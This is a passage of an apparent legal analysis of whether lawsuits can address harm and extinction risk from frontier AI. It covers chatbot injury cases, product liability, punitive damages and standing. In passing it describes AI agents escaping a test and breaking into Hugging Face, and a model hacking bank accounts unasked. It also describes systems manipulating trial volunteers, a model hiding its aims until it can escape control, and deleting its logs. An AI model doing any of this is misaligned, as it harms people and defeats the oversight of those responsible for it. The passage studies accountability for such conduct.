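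A claim for the cost of precautions might still fail if nobody has been injured yet. In 1995 a California appeal court held that a school district had no tort claim over asbestos in its buildings until the fibres had contaminated them. The claim is much weaker for extinction, because a plaintiff who built a bunker would find it hard to show that it was a reasonable precaution against something expected to kill everybody.

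### Is an AI model a product?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, often without proof that it was careless. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963, after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit William Greenman on the forehead. The court wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable for an article it "places on the market" if a defect "causes injury to a human being". The neighbour's case meets neither condition, because she is unhurt and the model is still in the data centre.

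The requirement that a product be on the market also matters after an injury. If a model escapes during a test and damages a hospital's computers, the developer hasn't sold it to anyone, so product liability fits the case less well than it would if the model had been released.

An injured plaintiff must identify a defect in the product. One test compares the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a lawsuit over ChatGPT that relies on it. Another weighs the risks of the design against its benefits. In California the second test favours plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A frontier developer would then have to present its safety case in court, but only for the design feature that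 caused the injury.

A product can also be defective because the manufacturer failed to warn people about its dangers. Warnings protect only people who can decide not to use the product, so a developer could not discharge its duty to bystanders by disclosing the risk of extinction in its terms of service.

Software has long fit awkwardly into product liability law. In 1991 a federal appeal court in California ruled on a case brought by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. The court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product, but it remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. Developers now tend to compare their chatbots to the book, while plaintiffs compare them to products such as power tools.

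### Chatbot injury cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims and also let them continue against the company's two co-founders and Google, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

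Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's ruling, which treated the app as a product for claims about its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) sees this as an extension of earlier social media rulings, in which judges looked at how a platform works rather than what its users post. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeal court has tested the ruling in that case.

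Conway's distinction may work better for AI agents than for chatbots. When an agent empties a bank account, the defect lies in what it does, not in an idea it expresses. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer would compare the text to the book about mushrooms. On this reasoning, a plaintiff could find it easier to sue over loss of control than over misuse, provided the company had released the model.

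Most of the later cases concern OpenAI. The National Law Review reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve lawsuits over psychological harm linked to ChatGPT. By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, make one of the clearest arguments about design. They allege that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day plan for coming off her seizure medication and encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's main point concerns OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users can't override the refusal to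 reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice is weaker. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and could have set one here. OpenAI has called the death heartbreaking and says it has since discontinued the model.

OpenAI has concentrated on causation in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the chatbot. A developer whose model helped a terrorist would similarly argue that the attack would have happened anyway and that the attacker broke the terms of use.

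The shooting cases come closer to that situation, because the people suing never used the chatbot. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI argues, among other defences, that ChatGPT is not a product in the civil suits over the Florida State University shooting. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

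On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account the previous June over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's own reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended alerting the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold.

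Families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 suits against OpenAI over the shooting. On 18 November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company argues that ChatGPT is an online service, not a tangible product, and that the First Amendment protects the conversations. It also denies any duty to warn. California has required psychotherapists to give some warnings since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did. OpenAI replies that neither it nor its chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

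On 17 December, the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, will hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. On 3 December she ordered the release of the chat logs, with limited redactions such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In April, another federal judge ruled that a related case pending in state court was not enough reason to throw out a suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Neither ruling decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI was negligent.

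### What a smaller injury can prove

Unlike the neighbour in Pittsburgh, the people in these cases have been injured, but their lawsuits could still help her. If a court held that a frontier model is a product, or that its developer owes a duty to strangers, it would be deciding a point that would also arise in a case about a much larger disaster. Lawyers can also demand internal documents. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, more than 29,000 messages were at issue, and the plaintiffs want to establish who at OpenAI saw the warnings and who overruled them. A similar case about a model that escaped could reveal which safety tests the company had failed.

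A lawsuit over a small injury won't necessarily show whether a developer was careless about larger risks, because a careless defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. The standard example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her own foot and breaks a toe. The adult was negligent because the child might shoot somebody, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Similarly, a jury that found ChatGPT too encouraging to a suicidal teenager would not have decided whether OpenAI can contain its agents.

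The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the kind of danger that matters for extinction. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could point to an actual intrusion and the cost of dealing with it. Negligence law seldom compensates purely financial losses, so the claim might depend largely on whether the agents had damaged data or machines. But a court that heard the case would have to decide how carefully a developer must contain its agents. If agents escaped again, the next plaintiff could much more easily show that the company had been warned.

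That process is slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that the vast majority settle first. Garcia's settlement may have been good for her family, but it ended the best-known case on whether a chatbot is a product. Some victims also never learn that they have a claim. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may not know that AI was involved or who developed it.

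A plaintiff can occasionally get protection while the harm is still going on. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. The plaintiff said the man had already used ChatGPT to harass her. She was one identifiable person afraid of another, and OpenAI had suspended the account before she sued.

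### California and Europe change the rules for developers

Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts without being told to. Before 2026, the developer might have argued in a California court that the model had acted on its own, much as a gun shop might blame a robber who used its gun. Assembly Bill 316 now rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The nonprofit cites this law in its suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

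The law leaves other defences in place, so a developer can still argue that its model didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, or that someone else was partly to blame. The foreseeability defence could revive the old argument that the model acted autonomously, since a model that surprises its makers is the usual example of one doing so. A judge might have to decide where one argument ends and the other begins. The law also creates no new kind of claim, so a plaintiff still needs an injury.

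The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, a point still in dispute in the Florida and California courts, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The 27 member states must write it into their own law. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the directive, claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court deciding whether a product was safe enough can consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer owes no less if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the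 damage. A victim of misuse would therefore be in a much better position under the directive than in most American states.

But the directive compensates only damage that has happened: death, personal injury including recognised psychological harm, destroyed property, and lost or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. A developer might try to use this defence for a model whose dangerous abilities no known test would have found, but the defence would be weak if the developer's own researchers had already described the danger in print.

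### Is building frontier AI like keeping a tiger?

American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite, for example, has to pay for the damage even if she took every precaution. Weil thinks courts should apply the same rule to building frontier AI. Plaintiffs would then not have to identify a careless step, which is the hardest part of a negligence case against a company that did all the standard tests.

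The *Restatement (Second)* tells judges to consider six factors:

- how high the risk of some harm is;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether the place is suitable for it;
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

No single factor is decisive. The newer *Restatement (Third)* shortens the list to whether the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether the activity is uncommon.

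Frontier training is uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies build the most capable models, just as most people live in buildings but few blast foundations. Where the training happens hardly matters, since an escaped model could do damage anywhere.

Two cases about dangerous liquids support different answers to whether a developer that took reasonable care could still be liable. In the first, in 1990, a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose toxic acrylonitrile had leaked from a railway tank car. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that proper maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. An AI developer would similarly argue that better isolation of the test would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the victim can prove negligence if the company was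 careless.

Weil answers that no developer knows how to make a very capable system safe, so some risk remains even with perfect care. He quotes a letter in which Anthropic told California lawmakers that AI safety is "a nascent field" whose best practices are still "the subject of original scientific research". His argument seems right for future models more capable than the people checking them, but it is less convincing for a present-day model whose worst known accident came from a badly sealed test.

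The plaintiffs' better precedent is a 1972 decision of the Washington State Supreme Court. A petrol trailer had broken away from its truck and spilled its load on a highway, and a 17-year-old girl drove into the spill and burned to death. The court applied strict liability, partly because such a fire tends to destroy the evidence of what caused it. Some AI accidents would also destroy evidence, for instance if an escaping system deleted its own logs.

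Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier development could conceivably qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, but note that courts are generally hesitant to expand that category. They add that courts typically refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its possession. A person who sets off dynamite is liable for the harm, but the factory that sold it usually isn't unless the dynamite was defective. A developer that loses control of a model on its own computers is like the person who sets off the dynamite. A developer that sells access to a criminal will argue that it is like the factory, but it still runs the model on its own servers, whereas the factory has handed over the dynamite.

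The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would have state legislatures declare that developing, training or releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. The proposal is a sign that the question is unsettled, because the institute would have less reason to ask for a statute if its lawyers thought judges would reach that conclusion themselves. The bill would also make a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that follows within five years, which would remove the factory's defence.

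Even this bill would not help the neighbour, because it imposes liability only for catastrophic harm that a model has already caused, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage in a year. A state attorney general could ask for an injunction, but the bill doesn't describe any violation that a company could commit before the catastrophe. The common law of dangerous activities has the same limit, so a tiger's owner is liable when it bites someone but owes nothing to someone next door who only loses sleep over it.

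The bill also excludes smaller disasters, such as an escape that killed three people. The victims' families would have to rely on negligence or persuade a judge that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on those smaller accidents. He imagines a drug company that uses an AI system to recruit people for a clinical trial with severe side effects. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them fall badly ill, though nobody at the company wanted this. On top of compensation for their illness, the company would owe punitive damages reflecting the greater harm that a system that deceives people might have caused.

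Suppose a developer has a net worth of $50 billion, and the catastrophe would kill a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, of which the developer could not pay $9.95 trillion. Weil would recover that unpaid sum in advance by spreading it over smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots, so the size of each award would depend on how often those accidents happen.

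| Warning shots for each catastrophe | Punitive award for each warning shot | Compared with the company's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $9.95 billion | One-fifth |
| 200 | $49.75 billion | Almost all of it |
| 10 | $995 billion | About 20 times |

The first row is Weil's favourable case, in which the company can afford the award and so has a reason to care about the whole risk. In the third row, the award is far more than the company owns. Weil accepts that with only 10 warning shots for each catastrophe, punitive damages would be unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. For human extinction, with 8.3 billion lives valued in the same way, the company could afford the award only if there were about 1.7 million warning shots for every extinction.

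Weil may be conceding too much, because an award can change what a company does without covering the whole loss. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and a $200 million precaution would halve the chance of both the catastrophe and the warning shots. With ordinary damages alone, the company's expected payout is $50 million, so the precaution saves only $25 million and the company won't take it. In the third row, there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a warning shot that leads to an award of all the company's $50 billion. The expected payout rises to about $550 million and the precaution saves about $275 million, so the company takes it.

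The example assumes that the precaution reduces both dangers. A company could instead spend its money on making the small accidents rarer, for example by training the model not to lie to volunteers in clinical trials. Its bill would fall, but the chance of a catastrophe might not change.

Critics have also doubted whether anyone could predict the awards. The jury would need to decide how many accidents like this one happen for each catastrophe. If one expert says 1,000 and another says 100,000, the award is either about $10 billion or about $100 million, and a company can't plan around that. Weil admits that courts need better methods for estimating these risks and wants safety researchers to develop them. He answers the more general worry about innovation by arguing that liability leaves the decision to developers, who know more about their models than any regulator. If a model's benefits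 exceed its risks, he argues, customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

Weil proposes that regulators set a minimum level of insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier models, so a company would pay for the risk every year instead of once. But insurers would depend on the same undeveloped methods of measuring risk. California also doesn't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the legislature would have to change that rule before the scheme could work in the state where it is needed most.

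Judges might be the biggest obstacle to punitive awards this large. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so a company that had merely been unlucky would not owe punitive damages. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of more than nine times the plaintiff's compensation. If a clinical trial volunteer had injuries worth $1 million, the smallest award in the table would be nearly 10,000 times that amount.

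Weil has a precedent for counting harm that never happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award to a company that had lost only $19,000, in part because the fraudulent scheme against it could have cost it millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that this potential harm includes only what the plaintiff herself might have suffered. The volunteer could therefore count her own possible death but not everyone else's. A legislature could not override this ruling, because it rests on the Constitution. It could instead make developers pay the state a penalty after each warning shot, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

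Weil acknowledges other limits. A developer could move to a country with weaker liability rules, and American victims might then have no assets to seize. Damages would deter a government laboratory less than a company. If a developer publishes research that helps careless rivals catch up, people harmed by the rivals' models could not plausibly sue that developer.

The most serious difficulty is that the kind of system Weil fears most, a capable model that wants to escape human control, might behave perfectly until it had a good chance of succeeding. Before then there would be no manipulated volunteers, and so no lawsuit or award. If such early warnings turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

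## Who may sue over a danger that threatens everyone?

The woman who lives a mile from the Pittsburgh data centre can't collect damages for a disaster that hasn't happened, but she could ask a court for an injunction to stop the training run. In federal court she would first have to show standing. A judge can decide this at the start, and if she lacks standing, the case ends, even if the developer is plainly breaking the law.

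The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power only over "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as demanding three things of a plaintiff:

- an injury that is concrete, particular to her, and either actual or imminent;
- a link between that injury and what the defendant did;
- a good chance that a ruling in her favour would prevent or repair it.

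The San Francisco woman who wanted her ex-boyfriend locked out of ChatGPT would probably have passed this test, although she sued in state court, where it doesn't apply. According to Bloomberg Law, she said she was "in immediate danger" from the man, who had recently left a mental health facility. An order to keep his account locked would probably also have helped her.

### Eight billion plaintiffs

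Death is certainly a concrete injury, but it is less obvious that extinction is a particular one. Federal judges turn away "generalized grievances", such as a citizen's complaint that the government is ignoring the Constitution, and the neighbour shares her danger with everyone alive. She has a good answer, because she will lose her own life if the model kills everyone. The Supreme Court said in 1998 that when a disaster injures a great many people, each of them can still sue. It had explained in 1973 that otherwise nobody could challenge the most widespread harms.

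Imminence is harder to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would use it to listen to their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It said that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target and whether it would succeed. Some of them had paid for flights to talk to their contacts in person, but the majority held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending.

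A lawyer for an AI company would describe loss of control as the same sort of chain, in which the model has to become dangerous, slip past the company's safeguards, and then defeat everyone who tries to stop it. The neighbour would reply that the Supreme Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as an alternative, most clearly in a 2014 case. The Court has never said what percentage counts as substantial.

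Some courts have let plaintiffs sue over very small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington heard an environmental group's challenge to continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from it at about 1 in 200,000. The court found standing because the group had nearly half a million members and two to four of them would probably fall ill. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, one training run carries a 1 in 475 risk of death for each person, about 400 times higher.

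The comparison helps the neighbour less than it seems to. Cancer would strike only some of the group's members, so a large membership made it likely that somebody would be hurt. Extinction would kill all the members or none, so however many people joined the neighbour's suit, the chance that any of them would die from that run would still be 1 in 475. In 2007 the same court said that plaintiffs who complain of an increased risk must also show a substantial probability that the harm will happen to them.

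### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2025, representing himself. He brought five claims under Hawaii law: public nuisance, negligent design, breach of the public trust, and product liability for defective design and for failure to warn. He wanted the judge to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed it had "comprehensive safety measures". In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt says his demands would only hold the company to standards it had publicly endorsed.

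In September, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), holding that the harms were too speculative. To show this, she quoted eight passages from the complaint and stressed words such as "could", "may" and "potential". The passages concern lost jobs, tourism, the Hawaiian language and culture, military sites, misinformation and inequality.

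None of the eight concerns human extinction. Hunt's complaint described warnings about advanced AI from experts and OpenAI's own leaders, but Otake did not discuss whether a risk of being killed could count as an injury. A later plaintiff could plead a risk of her own death instead of damage to the tourist trade, and argue that *Hunt* did not decide the question. She would still face the "certainly impending" standard, which Otake quoted from *Clapper* without mentioning the "substantial risk" alternative.

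Otake also found that Hunt had no personal stake, since he hadn't shown that AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt replied that he had expert knowledge and years of advocacy, and that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts such involvement as a personal stake. Otake answered that the federal rules are stricter. Among other precedents, she cited a 1988 appeal by a computer specialist who had sued over the use of computers to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The appeal judges told him that his professional insight was irrelevant.

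Otake also couldn't see how banning OpenAI in Hawaii would remove the dangers Hunt described, because its competitors could still have offered similar systems there. The order would have been even less suited to preventing extinction, because OpenAI could have kept training models elsewhere, and an escaped model could spread across the state's border.

The neighbour's suit against one developer would face the same difficulty. In the earlier example, five companies together create a 10% risk of extinction over a decade, and rivals recreate nine-tenths of any risk that one company stops creating. If a court stopped one company for the whole decade, the total risk would fall from 10% to about 9.8%.

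Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the state wanted the federal government to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. American vehicles produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, but the Supreme Court held that a remedy could be enough if it slowed global warming without stopping it. Otake distinguished the case because Congress had given people a right to challenge the agency's decision, and plaintiffs with such a right face a looser test. That is a fair reading of one part of the opinion, but the Court's point about partial remedies doesn't obviously depend on that part, and a better-funded plaintiff would probably press the argument on appeal.

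OpenAI had also argued that AI risk is a political question for the other branches of government, as MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports. Otake didn't rule on that argument. She dismissed the public trust claim for good, because the doctrine binds state agencies and not private companies, and gave Hunt until 8 October to rewrite the other four claims.

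He filed a new complaint and again asked for an injunction, and on 9 October Otake ordered OpenAI to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that shutting it out of one state would not prevent them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No ruling on the new complaint had been reported by early December 2026.

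Otake's order also quotes *Cousart v. OpenAI*, which a federal judge in San Francisco had dismissed in May 2024. The plaintiffs mainly objected that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information taken from the internet, but their complaint also dwelt on the dangers of AI to humanity. The judge accepted that the technology might raise "grave concerns for society" but reminded them that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He objected to policy arguments that had swamped the legal claims, and didn't hold that nobody could ever have standing over AI risk.

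### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, seventeen years before Hunt's case, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the same Hawaii court to prevent the destruction of the Earth. CERN, a research organisation run by European governments, had built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the border between France and Switzerland that smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. Sancho and Wagner sued CERN and several American bodies that had helped to pay for the collider. They said the collisions might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a reaction that would convert the planet into an exotic kind of matter. They also had a third theory, involving particles called magnetic monopoles.

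The only American law that might have applied was the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that CERN's collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor dismissed the case in September without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. She added that they should make their argument through the political process, not the environmental statute.

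Wagner appealed. Three Ninth Circuit judges ruled in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that August, when the collider had been running at record energies for months. The judges upheld the dismissal on a different ground. They held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown only a "speculative fear", not a "credible threat of harm". They added that he would have lost even if the threat had been credible, because an American ruling would not have stopped the collider. CERN ran it, the American government didn't control CERN, and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. They also noted that the destruction of the Earth would in no way be due to a missing environmental report. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

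Suing in Europe was no easier, because CERN has immunity from legal process in France and Switzerland. In August 2008 a group of opponents instead brought a case against CERN's member states at the European Court of Human Rights. They asked the court to halt the collider's start-up as a threat to the right to life, and it refused to do so within days.

A German woman then tried to make her government oppose the experiments. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected her complaint in February 2010, for reasons that would matter to a plaintiff in an AI case. The judges said she had to explain how the experiments could cause the damage she alleged, even if that damage was the destruction of the Earth. A general mistrust of physics was not enough, they said, because anyone could then block any research by coming up with a suitable warning.

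### How should a judge weigh experts on the end of the world?

No judge in these cases had to decide whether the collider was dangerous. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) tried to work out how a judge could decide that. He thought there was a real chance that courts would face a genuine doomsday case before long, and he listed artificially intelligent machines among the possible causes.

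Before granting a temporary injunction, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more from a mistake. Delaying the collider would have cost money and held up discoveries. If the alleged danger is the loss of the whole planet, almost any probability above zero outweighs the harm of delay, so anyone with a frightening theory could stop any project. But a judge who ignored all such claims would also ignore any that were true.

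The judge therefore has to tell good theories from bad ones, and would normally rely on experts for that. But Johnson points out that in the black hole case every expert has a stake in the answer, whether a career in physics or a fear of being swallowed. No one can look inside a black hole to check, either. Johnson suggests that a judge who can't evaluate the physics can still examine the people and institutions that produced it, and proposes looking for four kinds of weakness.

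The theory itself may be unsound. In 1999, when people worried about a smaller collider on Long Island, physicists could answer that no such machine had nearly enough energy to make a black hole. Within two years, published papers predicted that the new collider might make them often if space had extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that the black holes would evaporate at once. By 2008 they had a better argument. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and dense stars that any dangerous black holes should have destroyed are still there. A judge can see, without following the mathematics, that the conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

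Faulty work, such as a calculation error, can also make an estimate wrong even when the theory behind it is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one report in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true chance in those cases is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

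Johnson's other two headings are "credulity and neglect" and "bias and influence". Under the first, a judge could ask whether anyone had seriously looked for a danger before saying there was none. Under the second, she would ask who wrote the safety case and who paid them. In the Hawaii case, the American government relied on a review by five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN.

These questions suit AI rather well. A judge can find out whether outsiders repeated the company's safety tests, whether managers overruled the staff who ran them, and how much the people who approved the model stood to gain from its release. Lawyers can get that sort of evidence from emails and witnesses, whereas neither a judge nor the company can work out from first principles whether a model will deceive its makers.

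The experts' incentives also differ. CERN's physicists said their own project was safe. Many of the warnings about AI come from people who own shares in the companies or gave them up, and a statement against the speaker's interest is usually more believable. The defence would answer that talk of a world-changing technology also attracts investors, and that some researchers have built careers on warning about AI.

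### Do admissions and escapes cure the collider plaintiffs' problems?

CERN's review found "no basis for any concerns", and Sancho and Wagner conceded in their complaint that scientists disagreed. AI plaintiffs, by contrast, face defendants who have admitted a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco quotes Altman and Amodei and alleges that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". The plaintiffs can also point to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

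Developers' admissions help most against the objection that the danger is speculative. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and "the defendant's chief executive puts the risk at one in four" is a far stronger allegation than "AI systems may worsen inequality". The first should establish a credible threat if any allegation could. The neighbour could also give the German judges the explanation they demanded, since researchers have described in detail how a model might escape.

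The admissions are much less specific about timing. In the 1992 case that set out the three-part test, the Supreme Court held that two women who wanted to protect endangered animals abroad lacked standing because they planned to go back to see them only "some day". A federal judge would probably find "within a decade" too vague as well. The neighbour could again cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the state relied partly on land it expected to lose to the sea by 2100, but in that case the sea had already begun to take the coast.

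Actual escapes by AI systems are of limited help to plaintiffs who weren't harmed by them. In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an injunction against chokeholds. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that he could seek damages but not the injunction, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. Since Lyons lacked standing to seek an injunction even though he had been choked himself, someone unharmed by the Hugging Face break-in will struggle to get standing by pointing to that incident. Even Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents were likely to break in again to get an injunction.

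Someone suing over AI would improve on Wagner's case most clearly on causation. Wagner was left suing a government that had paid for part of the machine but didn't run it. A plaintiff today can sue the companies that train the models. Most of those companies are in California, within reach of an American court.

Whether a court could remedy the danger depends on whom the plaintiff sues. An order against all the leading American companies would answer Otake's point about competitors, but not the point about developers in China. A judge who followed *Massachusetts v. EPA* might accept a partial reduction in the danger as enough, while one who followed *Hunt* might say that the world would be no safer.

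### State courts

Article III binds only federal courts, and each state decides who may sue in its own courts. California's constitution has no "cases" and "controversies" clause, but its courts still limit who may sue. In 2022 a California appeals court turned away a job applicant whose complaint about a background check form involved no real harm to him. These limits come from state law, so a legislature can loosen them.

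Hunt might do better in Hawaii's state courts, which grant standing more readily when a case concerns the public interest. In his brief, he relied on Hawaii precedents, including a 2024 settlement in which young people got the state to commit to cutting transport emissions, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). A dismissal for lack of federal standing doesn't decide the merits, so it wouldn't by itself stop him from suing again in state court.

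A company sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court. Moving it to challenge the plaintiff's standing usually backfires, because a federal judge who finds no standing must send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

In California, much depends on the unfair competition law (UCL), which lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Until 2004, anyone could sue under it on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses, such as car repair shops and restaurants, over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice.

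That rule excludes someone whose only complaint is that she may die. A ChatGPT subscriber who says she paid because OpenAI called its product safe has lost money. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court let people sue on a similar basis after they bought locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." But the subscriber's loss comes from the advertising, and she would have trouble explaining how an unsafe training run had cost her anything.

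Organisations have a better route. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours on the problem. The California Supreme Court ruled that this was a loss of money or property, because the association had paid for staff time that it could have used elsewhere. To sue on this basis, an organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute began, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of preparing the lawsuit.

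Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names four plaintiffs in the San Francisco case. Public Citizen, founded in 1971, can easily show an existing mission of protecting consumers. A group that works only on AI safety also has a mission, but the companies could argue that warning people about AI is its ordinary work, so it diverted no resources. The nonprofits would have a stronger claim if they pointed to specific spending on harm that has already happened, such as staff time spent helping schools deal with chatbots. Money spent preparing for a future catastrophe is a harder case, and the *Aetna* ruling doesn't settle it.

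The same spending would do little to establish standing in a federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge by medical groups to the rules on an abortion drug. The groups had paid for studies and petitions opposing the rules, but the court said an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

### Attorneys general

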